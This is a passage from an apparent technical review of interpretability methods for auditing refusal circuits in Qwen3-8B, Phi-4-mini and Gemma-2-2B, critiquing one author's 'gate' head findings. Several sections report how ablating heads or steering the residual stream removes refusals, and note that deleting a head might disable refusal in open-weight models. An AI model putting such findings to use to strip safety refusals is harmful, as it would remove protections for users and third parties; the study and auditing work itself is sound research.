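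Self-repair also affects swaps. Rushing and Nanda's main results come from resample ablation, and a necessity test is the same operation with a better-chosen prompt. Later components can compensate for a control activation much as they do for an unrelated one. Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out after partial repair. This is less reassuring when even the leading candidates have small effects, because uneven repair could change their ranking.

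There is some evidence of backups in refusal itself. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for sets of features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Some features in these sets were inactive on the prompts being tested. When the researchers removed only the active features, many of the inactive ones switched on, and the models again refused many of the requests. These are learned features rather than attention heads, so the result does not show that refusal heads have dormant backups, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

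### Four toy circuits

The differences between ablation and swaps are easiest to see in circuits small enough to work out by hand. Let two heads, A and B, determine an outcome *y*, the push towards refusal. Each head outputs 1 on the sensitive prompt and 0 on the control unless stated otherwise. The ablation score of A, the tested head, is the fall in *y* on the sensitive prompt when the researcher sets A to 0. Necessity and sufficiency are defined as before, with *y* in place of the loss.

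In the maximum circuit, for instance, y is 1 on the sensitive prompt. Setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so y stays at 1 and both ablation and necessity are 0. On the control prompt, setting A to 1 raises y from 0 to 1, so sufficiency is 1.

| Circuit | Ablation | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of A and B (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of A and B (both are needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
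| A + B, with A always at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is a backup pair, which ablation and necessity both miss and only sufficiency detects. In the first three circuits, ablation and necessity agree exactly because A's control value happens to be zero. Replacing zero ablation with a swap on the sensitive prompt therefore does not reveal a backup. Running the test in the other direction, from the control prompt, does.

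Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this for circuits built from AND, OR and addition gates, which correspond to the minimum, the maximum and the average. Their proof concerns connections between components, and their analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Removing activity from the run of interest, as necessity tests do, recovers all of an AND gate but not all of an OR gate. Restoring activity, as sufficiency tests do, does the reverse. Both recover addition gates. Most methods for finding circuits only remove activity, so they tend to return incomplete OR gates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function.

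The constant head, A, has the opposite problem. It contributes half of y on the sensitive prompt, and removing it lowers y by 1, but swapping it changes nothing because its value is the same on both prompts. Ignoring A is correct if the audit aims to explain why the model treats the two prompts differently, since B accounts for the whole difference. But someone might well be able to disable refusal in an open-weight model by deleting A, so an auditor concerned with tampering should delete heads as well as swap them. Mean ablation would not reveal A's contribution, because it would replace A's value with the same value.

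Requiring both swap tests to be positive misses three of the four circuits. Frank bases his statistical test on the product of necessity and sufficiency, which is 0.25 for the average circuit and zero for the others. Under his labels, head A in the minimum circuit would be a candidate amplifier because it has necessity without sufficiency, although neither head comes after the other or strengthens its signal. He has no label for A in the maximum circuit, where it has sufficiency without necessity. Reporting the two measures separately would preserve the distinction between these cases.

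Self-repair can produce the same scores as a backup pair. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which a second component outputs 0 while the first works normally, and supplies the missing value when the first component's output differs from what the prompt requires. The first component then scores 0 on ablation, 0 on necessity and 1 on sufficiency, like a head in the maximum circuit. The second component scores 0 on all three because it outputs 0 on both prompts, which leaves nothing to remove or transfer. A researcher can find it only by disabling the first component and then checking again, which resembles what happened with the refusal features.

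Testing heads in combination would expose both kinds of backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads form 662,976 pairs, and a function with three backups would require testing larger groups. If larger models have more backups, that might also explain Frank's finding that single-head directional effects shrink with model size.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) avoid testing every combination of heads by adjusting all the heads at once. They multiply each head's *z* by a gate between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to find the gates that best preserve the model's performance on a task, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They fit the gates twice, first with a slight pressure towards 1 and then with a slight pressure towards 0. The gate is high both times for a head that helps performance and low both times for a head that hurts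 it. If the gate is high the first time and low the second, the head is irrelevant to the task, at least given the heads that remain.

In a backup pair, the pressure towards 0 should close one gate and leave the other open, and which one stays open may differ between runs. The results fit this. Across Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 84.0% of heads helped or hindered in at least one of ten runs. But in most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads helped in all ten runs on tests of syntax and common sense. Results were more stable on mathematics problems, where 18% to 38% of heads helped every time. Unstable fitting could also cause some of this variation, so these figures do not count backups directly.

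Nam and colleagues also compared their gates with swap-based tests on word-pair and pattern-completion tasks. They used each head's highest helpfulness score over 10 or 20 runs to avoid missing heads that only some runs had kept. Heads that the swaps identified scored significantly higher than the rest. But the gates shrink a head's output towards zero, so they would also keep the constant head in the last toy circuit, which a swap would miss.

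## Choosing the prompts, the outcome measure and the heads to test

An auditor cannot detect a head by swapping its output between two prompts if that output is the same on both, so her findings depend on which prompts she compares. They also depend on how she scores the model's output and which heads she tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method, and that a circuit's score can change a lot with seemingly minor details of the intervention.

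### Matched prompts

The prompt that supplies the swapped-in activations determines which components a swap can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian translation of the original sentence locates components that deal with the language.

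Frank's 120 political pairs cover 15 subjects, including Tibet, Taiwan, the one-child policy and labour rights, with eight pairs for each subject. Each control asks a similar question about a subject outside China. He pairs Tiananmen Square with the Berlin Wall, "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" with "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?", and China's claims in the South China Sea with Russia's in the Arctic. Each of his 120 safety pairs matches a harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure. He took 88 of the harmful requests from HarmBench and put together the other 32 by hand. The paper does not include the individual requests, so readers cannot judge from it how closely they match.

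Frank chose political controls of similar complexity and seriousness, but acknowledges that some mismatches may remain. The most obvious is that the two prompts in every pair concern different countries, so a head that only detects "China" could score well. The controls are also politically sensitive, so a head that responds to political controversy in general would produce much the same output for Xi and Putin and score close to zero, even if it contributed to refusal.

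Another control for the Tiananmen question would be "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1949?" Mao proclaimed the People's Republic there that year, so this control keeps the country and the place constant and changes only the event. If a head scored well against both this control and the Berlin one, the place name alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

The sensitive prompt also has to produce the behaviour under study. When automated judges classified Qwen3-8B's answers to the 120 political prompts, they counted only nine refusals: all eight answers about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong. This count is probably too low, since two human raters marked 22 and 44 of 120 answers as refusals in a separate run. Still, the model gave some kind of answer to most of the prompts. For those pairs, the swap measures what distinguishes, for example, an answer about Hong Kong from the answer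 to its control prompt, not what distinguishes an answer from a refusal. An auditor interested in refusal should report the refused pairs separately.

Even on a well-understood task, changing different words in the prompt can identify different heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 on the same kind of sentence as Senthil Kumar ("When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"). Swaps identified only one of the three main name-mover heads when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", but almost every version of the method identified all three when they changed the first two names instead. They recommend trying several such changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using small differences between prompts when searching for components, and a wide range of differences when confirming a circuit.

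Prompts of different lengths create a further mismatch. Treat each word and question mark as one token, and line up the Tiananmen and Berlin questions from the start:

| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompt | Tiananmen | Square | in | 1989 | ? | |
| Control prompt | the | Berlin | Wall | in | 1989 | ? |

A swap on the sensitive prompt then replaces the head's output at "Tiananmen" with its output at "the", and its output at "1989" with its output at "in". A head that responds to years would show a difference even though both prompts contain the same year. Real tokenisers split text differently, but an extra token has the same effect. It also shifts any formatting tokens after the question, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations were grouped by whether the model refused.

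Frank swaps only the positions that both prompts share, which does not solve this problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, takes a similar approach. Zhang and Nanda instead replace key words with related words that have the same number of tokens. Where that is impossible, a researcher can add random noise to the key words' vectors, but this may disrupt the mechanism under study. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, name-mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 26% on that name and 21% on the other. For an existing set of prompts like Frank's, a simpler check is to recalculate the scores using only pairs of equal length.

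### Outcome measures

An auditor can score the same intervention on refusal in at least four ways:

| Measure | What the auditor calculates |
|---|---|
| Refusal margin | Average score of refusal words minus the score of the control answer's first word |
| Loss on a fixed answer | How unlikely the model finds the control answer, averaged over its tokens |
| Probe projection | How far the model's activation extends along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls |
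| Written refusals | The share of complete responses that people or automated judges label as refusals |

The scores in the first row are logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda favour differences between logits partly because a component that raises both scores equally does not affect the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a component can shift such a difference by about the same amount whatever the difference was beforehand. The resulting change in probability, however, depends on the starting difference. Suppose a model chooses between only two first words, "Sorry" and "The", and a head adds 2 to the score of "Sorry". The probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.2% to 1.8% if the word starts 6 points behind, but from 27% to 73% if it starts 1 point behind.

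An audit that measures probability can also miss a head that works against the behaviour. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 before the swap, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head known to suppress the correct name lowered it by 0.022, less than their detection threshold of about 0.027. A refusal audit would have the same problem if it measured the probability of refusal on harmless prompts, where it is already close to zero.

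The refusal margin is also imperfect because it can fall either when the refusal words score lower or when the answer word scores higher, and the margin alone doesn't distinguish the two. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a swap that merely damages the model may pull all the scores closer together. In a refusal audit, this would shrink a large refusal margin and look like evidence that the swapped component is necessary for refusal. They recommend checking the individual scores as well as the difference.

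The margin also depends on which words the auditor picks. Frank compared four definitions of the margin in Qwen3-8B using direct logit attribution, which applies the margin to each head's own output. The definitions that took the answer word from each control prompt ranked the heads almost identically (correlations of 0.994 to 0.997) and agreed on the top five. Using "The" as the answer word for every prompt gave a similar overall ranking (correlations of 0.982 to 0.986), but only two heads from that top five were also in the other definitions' top five. Frank reports this as an overlap of 0.25, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either.

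The head that he later identified as Qwen3-8B's gate ranked between 277th and 314th of 1,152 under all four definitions, so choosing a different definition would not have brought it near the top. The check averages the absolute difference on each pair, so it does not exactly repeat his original screen, which averaged the signed differences before taking the absolute value. It also does not test how robust the swaps are, because he scores those by the loss.

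The loss requires no list of refusal words and covers more than the first token. But it measures how likely the control answer is, not how likely the model is to refuse. If a swap made the model describe Tiananmen accurately instead of refusing, the loss on an answer about the Berlin Wall might hardly change.

The length of the answer can also affect the result. Once the start of an answer is in the context, the rest may be fairly predictable under either prompt. Suppose the gap in loss is 5 nats on the first token and 0.2 on each later one, and a swap closes 0.5 nats of the first token's gap but leaves the later gaps unchanged. For a ten-token answer, necessity is 0.5 / 6.8, or 7.4% of the gap. For a 20-token answer, it is 0.5 / 8.8, or 5.7%. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret if the answers are similar in length.

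A probe projection is a less direct measure of behaviour. Frank uses one in a separate experiment and reports the average absolute change, because positive and negative changes cancelled out across his prompts. That average is positive even if a swap has only random effects, so it needs to be compared with a baseline from other heads.

He also tested whether a similar projection could predict refusal in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Across 96 human-labelled responses, the change in the projection had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. After he controlled for the type of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The projection helped distinguish interventions that reduced refusal from those that did not, but it showed no sign of predicting which prompts the model would refuse under a given intervention. However, three of the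 five interventions produced almost uniform outcomes, so the test had little chance of finding such a relationship.

Written refusals are the outcome closest to what an auditor wants to know about, but they are a poor measure for finding heads. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal margin is above zero, the margin is 1.0, and each of three heads adds 0.4 to it. Removing one head leaves 0.6 and removing two leaves 0.2, so the model still refuses until all three are removed. Counting refusals while removing one head at a time would therefore give each head a score of zero. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for finding components and consider yes-or-no measures better suited to confirmation.

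Counting refusals also requires reliable labels. When Frank's automated judges were audited against human labels, the estimated refusal rate across his experiments on intervention strength rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 69.7% for Phi-4-mini. An automated count can therefore be wrong by more than the effect of a single head. It seems best to search with a continuous measure and then have people label the responses from a smaller number of interventions.

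### From 1,152 heads to ten

Frank narrowed down the heads in Qwen3-8B in three stages:

1. He scored all 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution on 24 matched pairs.
2. He applied directional interventions to candidate heads and ranked them by the effect on the loss.
3. He swapped the ten highest-ranked heads, first on the 24 pairs and later on 120.

The gate ranked 149th in the first stage, so a cut-off at the top 100 would have excluded it. This is a serious limitation in a screen for gates, which work mainly through later components. The directional intervention does let those components respond, but it changes only one direction in each head. A gate that carried its signal along another direction might not reach the third stage.

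Swapping *K* heads on *n* pairs takes about 4*nK* forward passes. Testing all 1,152 heads on 120 pairs would therefore take 552,960 passes, compared with 4,800 for Frank's ten heads. An efficient implementation could roughly halve the larger figure by storing each pair's two runs without an intervention, which are the same for every head. It would then need 2*n*(*K* + 1) passes, or 276,720, plus the computation to generate the answers. Testing every head this way on the 24 original pairs would take 55,344 passes.

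### Attribution patching

Attribution patching offers a cheaper way to screen every head. It estimates what a swap would do from the gradient, which measures how quickly the outcome changes as each number in the activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient · (new activation − old activation)

The researcher runs the model on both prompts to get the two activations, then computes the gradient with one backward pass through the network, starting from the outcome. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that these three passes give estimates for all components at once. For Frank's 120 pairs, estimating every head's necessity would take 360 passes. Another 120 backward passes, on the control runs, would add estimates of sufficiency. Unlike direct logit attribution, the estimate includes effects through later components, so it seems a more natural first screen for gates.

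The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly from the old activation to the new one. This fails badly when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head's attention to a token is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a match score, and a swap changes the score from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 99.8% to 0.2%. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.0025 × −12, a fall of only 3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses when they patched queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They removed many of them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them.

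A second kind of error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects oppose each other. If a head directly adds 1.00 to the outcome and indirectly subtracts 0.90, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10%, as 0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To limit these errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results.

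In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects, depending on the model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on a factual one. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and found that curvature at the patched component itself was almost useless for predicting the error. These errors could be a particular problem for gates, whose influence depends on how later components respond.

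The screen may still keep most of the important heads. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. But one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang reduce these errors by also estimating how the gradient changes along the path between the two activations:

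corrected effect = gradient · *d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*

Here *d* is the new activation minus the old one, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The researcher can calculate the extra term with one more backward pass, without building the matrix. If the term is large compared with the original estimate, that estimate may be unreliable. The correction moved the GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th and reduced the error on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%. In Pythia-410M, however, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

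Zhang and Wang also needed the true effects to calculate these errors, so they patched components directly in Llama-3.1-8B, on as many as 200 prompts. An exhaustive search of Qwen3-8B's heads therefore seems possible, at least in one direction, though it would take a lot of compute. In larger models, it is harder to avoid screening the heads first.

### How the screen shapes the finding

In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of screen changed which head appeared to be the strongest candidate. When Frank used direct logit attribution, the leading candidate was a head in layer 77, near the end of the model's 80 layers, with a necessity of 1.3%. With a different attribution screen, he found a head in layer 26, about a third of the way through, with a necessity of 2.0% and slightly negative sufficiency.

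The choice among the swapped heads also depends on how they are scored. For Qwen3-8B, Frank multiplies necessity by sufficiency, a rule that would give Llama-3.3-70B's layer-26 head a score of zero. In his comparison of 12 models, he instead adds the two and keeps their signs, which allows that head to become the listed candidate for Llama-3.3-70B.

The same concern applies to Qwen3-8B, where Frank did not swap the head that ranked first in the alternative screen. The evidence therefore supports calling his gate the strongest of the ten candidates he swapped, but not the strongest in the model. Using more pairs would make the scores of those ten heads more precise, but would provide no information about the 1,142 heads he didn't swap.

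Kramár and colleagues note that wrongly including a head does little harm, because the swap will reveal the mistake, but a head missed by the screen won't be found later. They propose patching random groups of the remaining components and comparing the results for groups with and without each one. This puts a statistical upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. The calculation assumes that effects are roughly additive, so it could still miss backup heads. Even so, applying it to the untested heads in Qwen3-8B would provide some evidence about whether Frank's screens missed a stronger gate.

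## An audit of refusal in three models

Frank ran his full audit on three small models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model he screened the attention heads, swapped the most promising ones and disabled the leading candidate to see whether later heads depended on it. He also checked whether some of these interventions changed the models' written answers. The Qwen prompts concern Chinese politics, while the audits of Phi and Gemma examine refusals of harmful requests. The results come from the sixth version of the paper, except for some details that appear only in an earlier version.

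### Finding the gate in Qwen

Frank calls head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) Qwen's gate. Direct logit attribution gave little reason to examine this head, ranking it 149th of 1,152 on the 24 pairs used for discovery and 292nd on the larger set of 120. In an earlier version of the paper, heads in layers 22 and 23 took 13 of the top 20 places.

The directional intervention moved L17.H17 up to sixth place, with an effect of 1.8%. The top head was L22.H7, at 8.8%. An auditor who stopped at this stage would probably have reported L22.H7 as the most important head in the circuit.

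Frank then swapped the ten highest-ranked heads. The gate, L17.H17, had the largest product of necessity (1.13% of the gap) and sufficiency (0.34%), and a permutation test suggests this is unlikely to be due to chance. But both effects are small, and L22.H7 had a necessity of 0.8% in an earlier version, so the gate's lead in necessity alone is small.

The earlier version also reports that L17.H17 attended mainly to the politically sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls. The heads in layers 22 and 23 attended to formatting and position tokens on both sets of prompts. This fits the idea that the gate reads the question and the later heads strengthen an existing signal. The same pattern would fit equally well if L17.H17 picked out Chinese names and places, since the controls contain none.

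Another argument for the gate became weaker between versions. Frank ranked the heads by how much each one wrote along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. The gate, L17.H17, came second among heads up to layer 17 but dropped out of the top 20 when he included later layers. He initially took this drop as a sign that later heads amplify the gate's signal. In the latest version, he notes that the gate's contribution is the same in both rankings and that its rank falls only because the second ranking includes more heads, so the drop is not evidence of amplification.

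The candidate amplifiers are fairly stable. L22.H7, L23.H2 and L22.H4 were the top three heads in the directional screen on sets of 24, 32 and 120 pairs, although the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed with the prompts.

### The gates in Phi and Gemma

In the other two models, the directional intervention and the swap select the same head.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
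| Gate | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Necessity (% of gap) | 1.13 | 3.37 | 8.45 |
| Sufficiency (% of gap) | 0.34 | 3.31 | 1.34 |
| Top head by directional intervention | L22.H7 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Its effect on the loss (nats per token) | 0.137 | 1.422 | 1.015 |

The swaps were therefore not needed to find the head in Phi and Gemma, but they did provide evidence of sufficiency. The directional intervention cannot provide this evidence because Frank applies it only to the sensitive prompt.

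Multiplying the necessity and sufficiency percentages gives about 11 for both Phi and Gemma. Phi's gate moves the outcome by about the same amount in each direction, but the necessity of Gemma's gate is six times its sufficiency. This would make sense if refusal in Gemma needs several heads to be in their sensitive state at once, as in the minimum circuit described earlier. The percentages alone cannot show whether this is the reason, because the same change in a head could affect the loss differently depending on how likely the control answer already was.

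It is unclear what these percentages measure. In the earlier version, Frank described scoring the swaps by direct logit attribution instead of by the loss, which should give different numbers. But both versions list the same necessity for all three models, to one decimal place. He probably corrected his description of the test and kept the results.

### Disabling the gate

A swap shows that a head affects the outcome, but not that the later heads depend on it. Frank tests this with a knockout: he sets the gate's result, *z*, to zero, lets the model continue and remeasures a selection of other heads. For each of these heads he calculates:

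D = direct push towards refusal on the sensitive prompt − direct push on the control

knockout effect = D with the gate zeroed − D normally

A negative effect means the head contributes less to the difference between the two prompts once the gate is removed. Taking the difference between prompts cancels any change common to both, which addresses one problem with zero ablation. The direction of the dependence is clear because layer 22 cannot affect what layer 17 has already computed for the same prompt.

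In Qwen, for example, zeroing the gate lowered D for L22.H7 by 0.028, or about 17% of its normal value. The full results for the later heads, on 120 pairs per model, are:

| Model | Heads that fell | No clear change | Heads that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L22.H7 (−0.0280), L23.H2 (−0.0197), L22.H5 (−0.0057), L22.H4 (−0.0039), L23.H3 (−0.0024) | None | L22.H6 (+0.0183) |
| Phi-4-mini | L29.H18 (−0.257), L26.H9 (−0.192), L26.H11 (−0.147) | L27.H19 (−0.015) | L16.H13 (+0.060) |
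| Gemma-2-2B | L15.H2 (−0.0097), L16.H1 (−0.0049) | None | L15.H7 (+0.0033) |

The contribution fell in five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. The evidence for individual heads varies a lot. In Qwen, the 95% intervals for L22.H4 and L23.H3 only just exclude zero, and Frank calculated each interval separately. If he had corrected for testing six heads, those two would probably no longer count as clear falls.

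Percentages can also be misleading. In the earlier version, L22.H5 has the largest percentage fall in Qwen, at 26%, but its normal contribution is so small that its absolute fall is only a fifth of L22.H7's.

Phi's result is harder to explain. Frank calls L16.H13 the model's top amplifier, but its contribution rose slightly when he zeroed the gate. If the head mainly amplified the gate's signal, its contribution should have fallen. The head may respond to the same sensitive content through another route, or it may partly compensate for the missing gate, as in the cases of self-repair described earlier. Either way, the gate does not simply switch on Phi's strongest amplifier.

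In Gemma, Frank also selected one head in layer 8 and one in layer 12. Both come before layer 13, so disabling the gate cannot change their output. Their measured contributions still changed, one falling by 0.0010 and the other rising by 0.0004. This happened because direct logit attribution divides every head's output by a scaling factor for the final residual stream, and zeroing the gate changes that factor. The earlier version counted the layer-12 head as one of three suppressed amplifiers out of five, but the latest version excludes both heads.

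The same rescaling affects the heads after the gate. It probably does not explain the largest changes, because a common factor would change every head by about the same percentage, and the drops in Qwen ranged from 5% to 26%. Holding the factor fixed during the knockout, as Rushing and Nanda suggest for ablations generally, would show whether it does.

Disabling almost any head might disturb later ones, so Frank repeated the knockout in Qwen with ten random heads from similar depths. Disabling the gate reduced the selected later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with an average of 3.9% and a maximum of 7.7% for the random heads.

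This suggests that an arbitrary head at that depth would produce over a third of the gate's apparent effect. The rest looks specific to the gate, but the comparison used only 20 pairs, and Frank calls it exploratory. If the gate were no different from the ten random heads, it would still have a one-in-eleven chance of ranking first. Huang argues that a causal claim from a single-head ablation needs matched controls on prompts that were not used to choose the head. A larger comparison on new prompts, in all three models, would meet that standard.

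### The share of the MLP blocks

The gate and its amplifiers are all attention heads, but MLP blocks also supply much of the refusal signal. Measured by direct logit attribution, their share in Qwen is about 23% on the 120 varied pairs and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

Frank also swapped the output of whole MLP blocks in Qwen. He scored these swaps by the average absolute change along the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. The most influential blocks had a necessity of 5.2 to 8.7 on this scale, compared with about 2.0 for the gate. Zeroing a block changed the score by up to about 70. These larger effects are unsurprising because a whole block is a far larger part of the model than one head.

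The more useful result is that the gate keeps most of its internal effect even where the MLP blocks contribute more directly. Frank divided the prompts at the median MLP share, and the gate's necessity was 1.84 on the 61 prompts with a higher share and 2.22 on the other 59. Neither test involves written answers.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined how attention and MLP components interact. Using pairs of harmful and benign requests, they replaced the complete attention output of several layers, at the position where the reply begins, with the output from the other prompt in the pair. They then repeated the swap while holding the MLP outputs in selected later layers at their original values. If the attention layers affect refusal through those MLP blocks, holding the blocks fixed should cancel much of the swap's effect.

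In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, it cancelled 65% of the change in the refusal score in one direction and 69% in the other. In Qwen3.5-9B, it cancelled only 19% and 11%.

A further test on 50 new pairs is more directly relevant to Frank's circuit. In Qwen3-8B, Weng and colleagues swapped the attention outputs of layers 16 to 19, which include the gate's layer. The effect of the swap fell by 79% when they held the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 fixed, but grew by about 35% when they instead held the attention outputs of those layers fixed.

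Frank's candidate amplifiers are attention heads in layers 22 and 23. If attention in layers 20 to 23 mainly amplified an upstream signal, holding it fixed should have weakened the effect. Instead, the attention heads in these layers, taken together, seem to have counteracted the change. This suggests that the main route from attention to refusal in this model passes through MLP blocks that Frank's circuit leaves out. It does not refute his result, because a few heads can amplify a signal while others in the same layers oppose it, and because Weng and colleagues used harmful requests, whereas Frank used political questions.

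*From Detection to Refusal* reports similar evidence from other models, in which disabling selected MLP neurons reduced the contribution of refusal heads more than disabling the heads that detect harm did.

### Whether written answers change

An audit of refusal should eventually examine what the model writes, and Frank did this most carefully for Phi. He generated 720 responses, one for each of 120 prompts under six conditions. Two raters labelled 198 of them, 33 per condition, without knowing which intervention had produced each response. They agreed on 194, and a third rater settled the other four.

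| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |
| A group of ten heads across several layers | 8 |

Intervening on the gate alone barely changed Phi's refusal rate. With so few responses, the true rate could have fallen by up to about 15 percentage points, but intervening on a head that controlled refusal would have lowered it much more.

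Intervening on the ten-head group changed Phi's behaviour. The 33 prompts varied between conditions, but 15 appeared both at baseline and with the ten-head intervention. Phi stopped refusing on 11 of those 15 and did not start refusing on any. The larger group had a smaller effect, perhaps because it included heads that counteract refusal. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter more than the number.

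The human labelling has one weakness, which Frank discloses. He had planned to have more responses labelled twice, but cut the number to 198 after the first rater had attempted 320. By then he had seen that rater's total counts, though not the counts for each condition. He selected the 198 responses without using their labels or text, so a serious bias seems unlikely, but he treats the analysis as post hoc.

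The result was different for Gemma. When Frank intervened on all the bands of heads he had selected, refusals on 30 prompts fell from 30 to 29, as counted by an automated check, even though Gemma's gate has the highest necessity of the three models, at 8.45%. A strong internal effect from one head evidently does not mean that intervening on a group of heads will change what the model writes.

For Qwen, he changed the residual stream instead of individual heads. He took the average difference between sensitive and control activations at an early layer where the model detects sensitive topics, and subtracted increasing multiples of it. Refusals on the eight Tiananmen questions fell from eight to zero. Adding the difference to control prompts increased refusals on some topics. At the highest strength, Qwen refused six of the eight controls for questions about internal party politics, but none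 of the controls for questions about Hong Kong. These counts come from automated labels on very small groups.

The residual stream carries the signal to every later component, which may explain why changing it had such a large effect on the answers. Zeroing one head leaves the signal available to all the others.

### Why a gate need not control the answer

A head can pass causal tests yet seem to have almost no effect on behaviour, because the swaps and the written answers measure different things. Giving Phi's gate its control activation closes only 3.37% of the gap in loss, and a model that leans strongly towards refusal will still refuse after a shift of that size.

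Other heads also contribute substantially. When Frank swapped ten heads in Phi together, their combined necessity was 3.31 times that of the gate alone, so the gate accounted for less than a third of it. He also found a group of heads whose contributions tended to fall when those of the gate's group rose, with a correlation of −0.86 across prompts between the leading heads. The model's answer depends on the balance between these groups and on the MLP blocks.

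Even the path through the amplifiers is weak when measured directly. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the gate and the amplifiers together supplied under 1% of Qwen's direct push towards refusal. If disabling the gate removes about a tenth of the amplifiers' share, this loss is less than 0.1% of the total direct push. The amplifiers may have a larger indirect effect through later components, but the knockout does not measure it.

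The internal measure that Frank tried as a predictor of refusal in Phi, described earlier, correlated with refusal at 0.43 across all the interventions but at −0.09 within them. Both can be true if, for example, a weak intervention shifts the measure by 1 to 2 units and leaves every refusal in place, while a strong one shifts it by 9 to 10 units and removes most of them. Pooling the responses then gives a clear correlation, because large shifts go with fewer refusals. Within the strong intervention, however, prompts with a shift of 10 units may be no more likely to lose their refusal than prompts with a shift of 9.

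"Gate" therefore seems too strong a word for the evidence. Closing a gate should stop most of what passes through it, whereas disabling L17.H17 reduces the later heads' contributions by about a tenth. The abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, still describes Frank's gate as "causally necessary". The latest version is worded more carefully and treats joint necessity and sufficiency as the mark of a candidate trigger. The measured effect of the gates also fell in all three models when he encoded the requests. This is further evidence that these heads respond to the content of a prompt, but it does not show that they determine the answer.

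### Independent checks

Frank is the paper's only author and funded the work himself. Nobody else appears to have published a rerun of the analysis in any of the three models. In the closest independent work, Weng and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, but they swapped the output of whole attention layers and did not test L17.H17. *From Detection to Refusal* covers six other models, so its results support the general pattern but are not evidence about these particular heads.

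Weng and colleagues provide a useful comparison for the written answers. Across 100 pairs in Qwen3-8B, their attention swap raised refusals of benign requests from 11 to 39, and holding the later MLP outputs fixed reduced that number to 14. In the other direction, compliance with harmful requests rose only from 7 to 16. An automated judge labeled the answers. The intervention covered several complete layers, each with 32 heads, and still left most refusals of harmful requests in place, so it would be surprising if a single head did more.

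A rerun would be fairly easy, since all three models have public weights and only a few heads need swapping. It could also use a step from Weng and colleagues, swapping the gate while holding the amplifiers at their original values. If most of the gate's effect disappeared, that would be much better evidence for the proposed chain than the knockout. If the effect remained, the gate would have to act mainly through other components.

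## Whether ablation fails in larger models

In the ICML abstract for the routing study, Frank claims that ablation becomes unreliable as models grow. He writes that the effect of ablating a single head is up to 58 times weaker at 72 billion parameters, that ablation misses gates that swaps identify, and that at scale swaps are "the only reliable audit". If he were right, an auditor who used only ablation on a large model could wrongly conclude that no head contributes much to refusal.

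### Twelve models and four pairs

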